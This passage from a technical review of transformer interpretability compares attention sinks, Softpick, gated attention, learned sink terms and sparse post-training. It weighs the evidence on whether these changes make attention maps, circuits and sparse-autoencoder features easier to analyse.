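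Another circuit shows how a model can use the term. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, one head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text, and a later head compares the result with its sink term. If $n$ tokens all have the score $x$, the attention they receive together is

$$\frac{n e^x}{n e^x+e^s}=\sigma(x+\log n-s)$$

With $s=5$ and a single token, a score of 2 gives an attention weight of 0.05 and a score of 8 gives 0.95, so the head acts as a switch. Gao and colleagues used their understanding of the circuit to predict its mistakes. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused an error, and a very long list diluted the average until the model closed a nested list incorrectly. Long lists caused the same failure in ordinary models of similar ability.

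The sink term is therefore part of this circuit's computation, so a researcher has to explain it too. This is easy because the head compares its scores with one fixed number.

These models also give a reason to doubt that low kurtosis is a sign of interpretability. As Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser, the kurtosis of the residual stream rose, which they take as evidence that fewer dimensions are active at a time. A vector with one large entry has high kurtosis whether that entry is in the same dimension at every token (an outlier dimension) or in a different one each time (which may be a useful code with one concept per dimension). Training that brings kurtosis down to 3 removes this second pattern along with the outlier dimensions.

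*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compared a sparse model with a dense counterpart and found that only sparse models have many individual weights that can be explained. This is further evidence that sparse weights make models easier to analyse, but they are a much stronger constraint than removing outliers. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability.

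### Softpick's attention maps

Softpick, one of the replacements for softmax, gives token $i$ the weight

$$a_i=\frac{\max(e^{x_i}-1,\;0)}{\sum_j |e^{x_j}-1|}$$

Softpick gives every token with a negative score an attention weight of exactly zero. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025) write in *Softpick* that this makes attention maps more legible. They trained matched models with softmax and Softpick at 340 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In the smaller Softpick model, 99.3 per cent of the attention weights were zero. In one example, a softmax head attended mainly to the first token, while the corresponding Softpick head was inactive on one text and attended to specific tokens in two others.

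The models are matched, but the only evidence that their maps are easier to read is a set of example maps and a count of zeros. Neither shows that people would draw more accurate conclusions from the maps. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) used three text-classification tasks to test whether sparsity makes attention easier to interpret. They found only a weak relationship between input words and the internal vectors at the same positions, whether or not attention was sparse. A sparse attention map can therefore highlight vectors that contain information from many other words. They conclude that sparsity may even make attention less plausible as an explanation.

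An empty attention map can also be misleading. Zuhri and colleagues called a head dead if its output was almost zero for at least 95 per cent of tokens. In the smaller Softpick model, 9.1 per cent of heads met this definition, but switching them off raised perplexity on WikiText from 26.5 to 65.4. Some of these heads evidently have an important effect on the remaining tokens, which someone looking at only a few sample texts could easily miss.

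At 1.8 billion parameters, 20.9 per cent of heads were dead, and switching them off had little effect. But the model's training loss was 0.12 higher than that of its softmax counterpart. One possible reason is that irrelevant tokens still add to the denominator. A token with a score of 2 gets a weight of 0.79 alongside two tokens with scores of −2, but only 0.07 alongside a hundred such tokens. If this prevents the model from using its attention properly, attention maps that are easier to read would not make up for it.

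### Testing the tools on language models

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, offer a more direct before-and-after test. They gave each attention connection a switch that is either open or closed:

$$A_{ij}\sim\text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)\big),\qquad y_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the ordinary softmax weight. The remaining weights are not rescaled, so a head can close all its switches and add nothing. Training then minimises the expected number of open connections while holding the loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its connections at a target loss of 3.50, where its loss before was 3.48. OLMo-7B kept 0.44 per cent at a target loss of 2.29, where its loss before was 2.25.

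Draye and colleagues used activation patching to find the smallest set of components that accounts for 90 per cent of a model's preference for the correct answer. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. The reduction in heads is better evidence of a more compact computation than the reduction in connections, which is weak evidence because a model with hardly any connections will have fewer of them in any circuit.

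This still does not isolate the effect of removing sinks. The method closes almost every connection, including many between ordinary tokens, so the circuits may be smaller for reasons mostly unrelated to the first token. The extra training alone could also change the model.

The comparisons described earlier, which test gates and learned sink terms in matched language models, measure perplexity, sinks, activation sizes and resistance to quantization. These results do not show whether sparse autoencoders, probes or circuit analysis work better on models with gates or learned sink terms, so that question remains open.

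Training suitable models would take fairly little compute. Zuhri and colleagues trained 340-million-parameter models with different attention mechanisms, using the same configuration for 10,000 steps each. The share of heads with a sink was 34.9 per cent with softmax, 8.8 per cent with a learned sink term and 2.0 per cent with gated attention. Researchers could train autoencoders on all three models and compare the error outside the first component, the share of features that recur between runs, and how well patching works. Applying Delisle and Tan's corrections to the softmax model would show whether changing the architecture has any benefit beyond those corrections.

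A feature dictionary for GPT-OSS or a gated Qwen model could not by itself show whether models trained without outliers are easier to analyse. Any difference from another model's dictionary could come from size, data or training, unless the two models differed only in the sink term or gate.

### Whether a gate is easier to read than a sink

The main objection to these modifications is that they move complexity rather than remove it. This happened with SoLU, an activation function meant to make each neuron respond to a single concept. SoLU suppresses small activations when others are large, but a LayerNorm placed after it can enlarge them again. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this as SoLU's main limitation, since concepts still mix through the normalisation.

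For attention, moving the no-op into a gate or a learned sink term can still make it easier to follow. To explain a sink in Llama, a researcher has to trace a massive activation across the whole network, from the block that writes it, through normalisation, to the key that attracts attention, and then to the block that cancels it. A per-head gate is a single number that the model computes from the current token with one set of weights, and a learned sink term is one constant per head.

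However, a gate makes attention maps harder to read. In an ordinary head, heavy attention to the first token is a sign that the head is nearly inactive, but a map does not show whether a gate is closed, so researchers have to multiply the map by the gate. A learned sink term avoids this problem because the weights on real tokens shrink when the head switches off. But researchers cannot tell when that happens from the sink term $s$ alone, because it also depends on the number of real tokens and their scores. With $s=5$, one token with a score of 2 receives 0.05 of the attention, while a hundred such tokens together receive 0.83.

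Gates that act on each dimension separately are the hardest to interpret. In an ordinary head, the matrix $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies from any token, and researchers can study it once for all texts. A per-dimension gate $g_t$ changes it to

$$W_O\,\text{diag}(g_t)\,W_V$$

which can differ at every token $t$. With 128 dimensions per head, there are 128 factors to explain instead of one. A per-head gate only scales the original matrix, so what the head copies stays the same. In the 15-billion-parameter model of Qiu and colleagues, the per-head gate gave almost nine tenths of the reduction in loss, so choosing the more readable version would cost little.

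Whichever mechanism a model uses, researchers still have to find out why a head switches off at one token and not at another. With a gate, they know where in the model this is determined, which helps in practice, but the gate's value can depend on anything in the residual stream.

### Features that share directions

Superposition is a larger obstacle to interpretability than outliers are. A model in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, and removing outliers does little to change this. Freeing two of a model's 4,096 dimensions adds only 0.05 per cent more room. Massive activations also occupy those dimensions only at spike tokens, so ordinary tokens could already use them.

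The available evidence is consistent with this. Adding registers left the local information in ordinary image patches almost unchanged. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant component from their autoencoders' input, between a third and more than half of all features still did not recur in another run. Optimisers that treat all directions alike remove large values from the axes, but nothing about them would make features overlap less.

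Sparse weights address superposition more directly, because a neuron with few connections cannot easily combine many features. But Gao and colleagues found that their more complex circuits still spread some concepts over several nodes, which the model also uses for other tasks.
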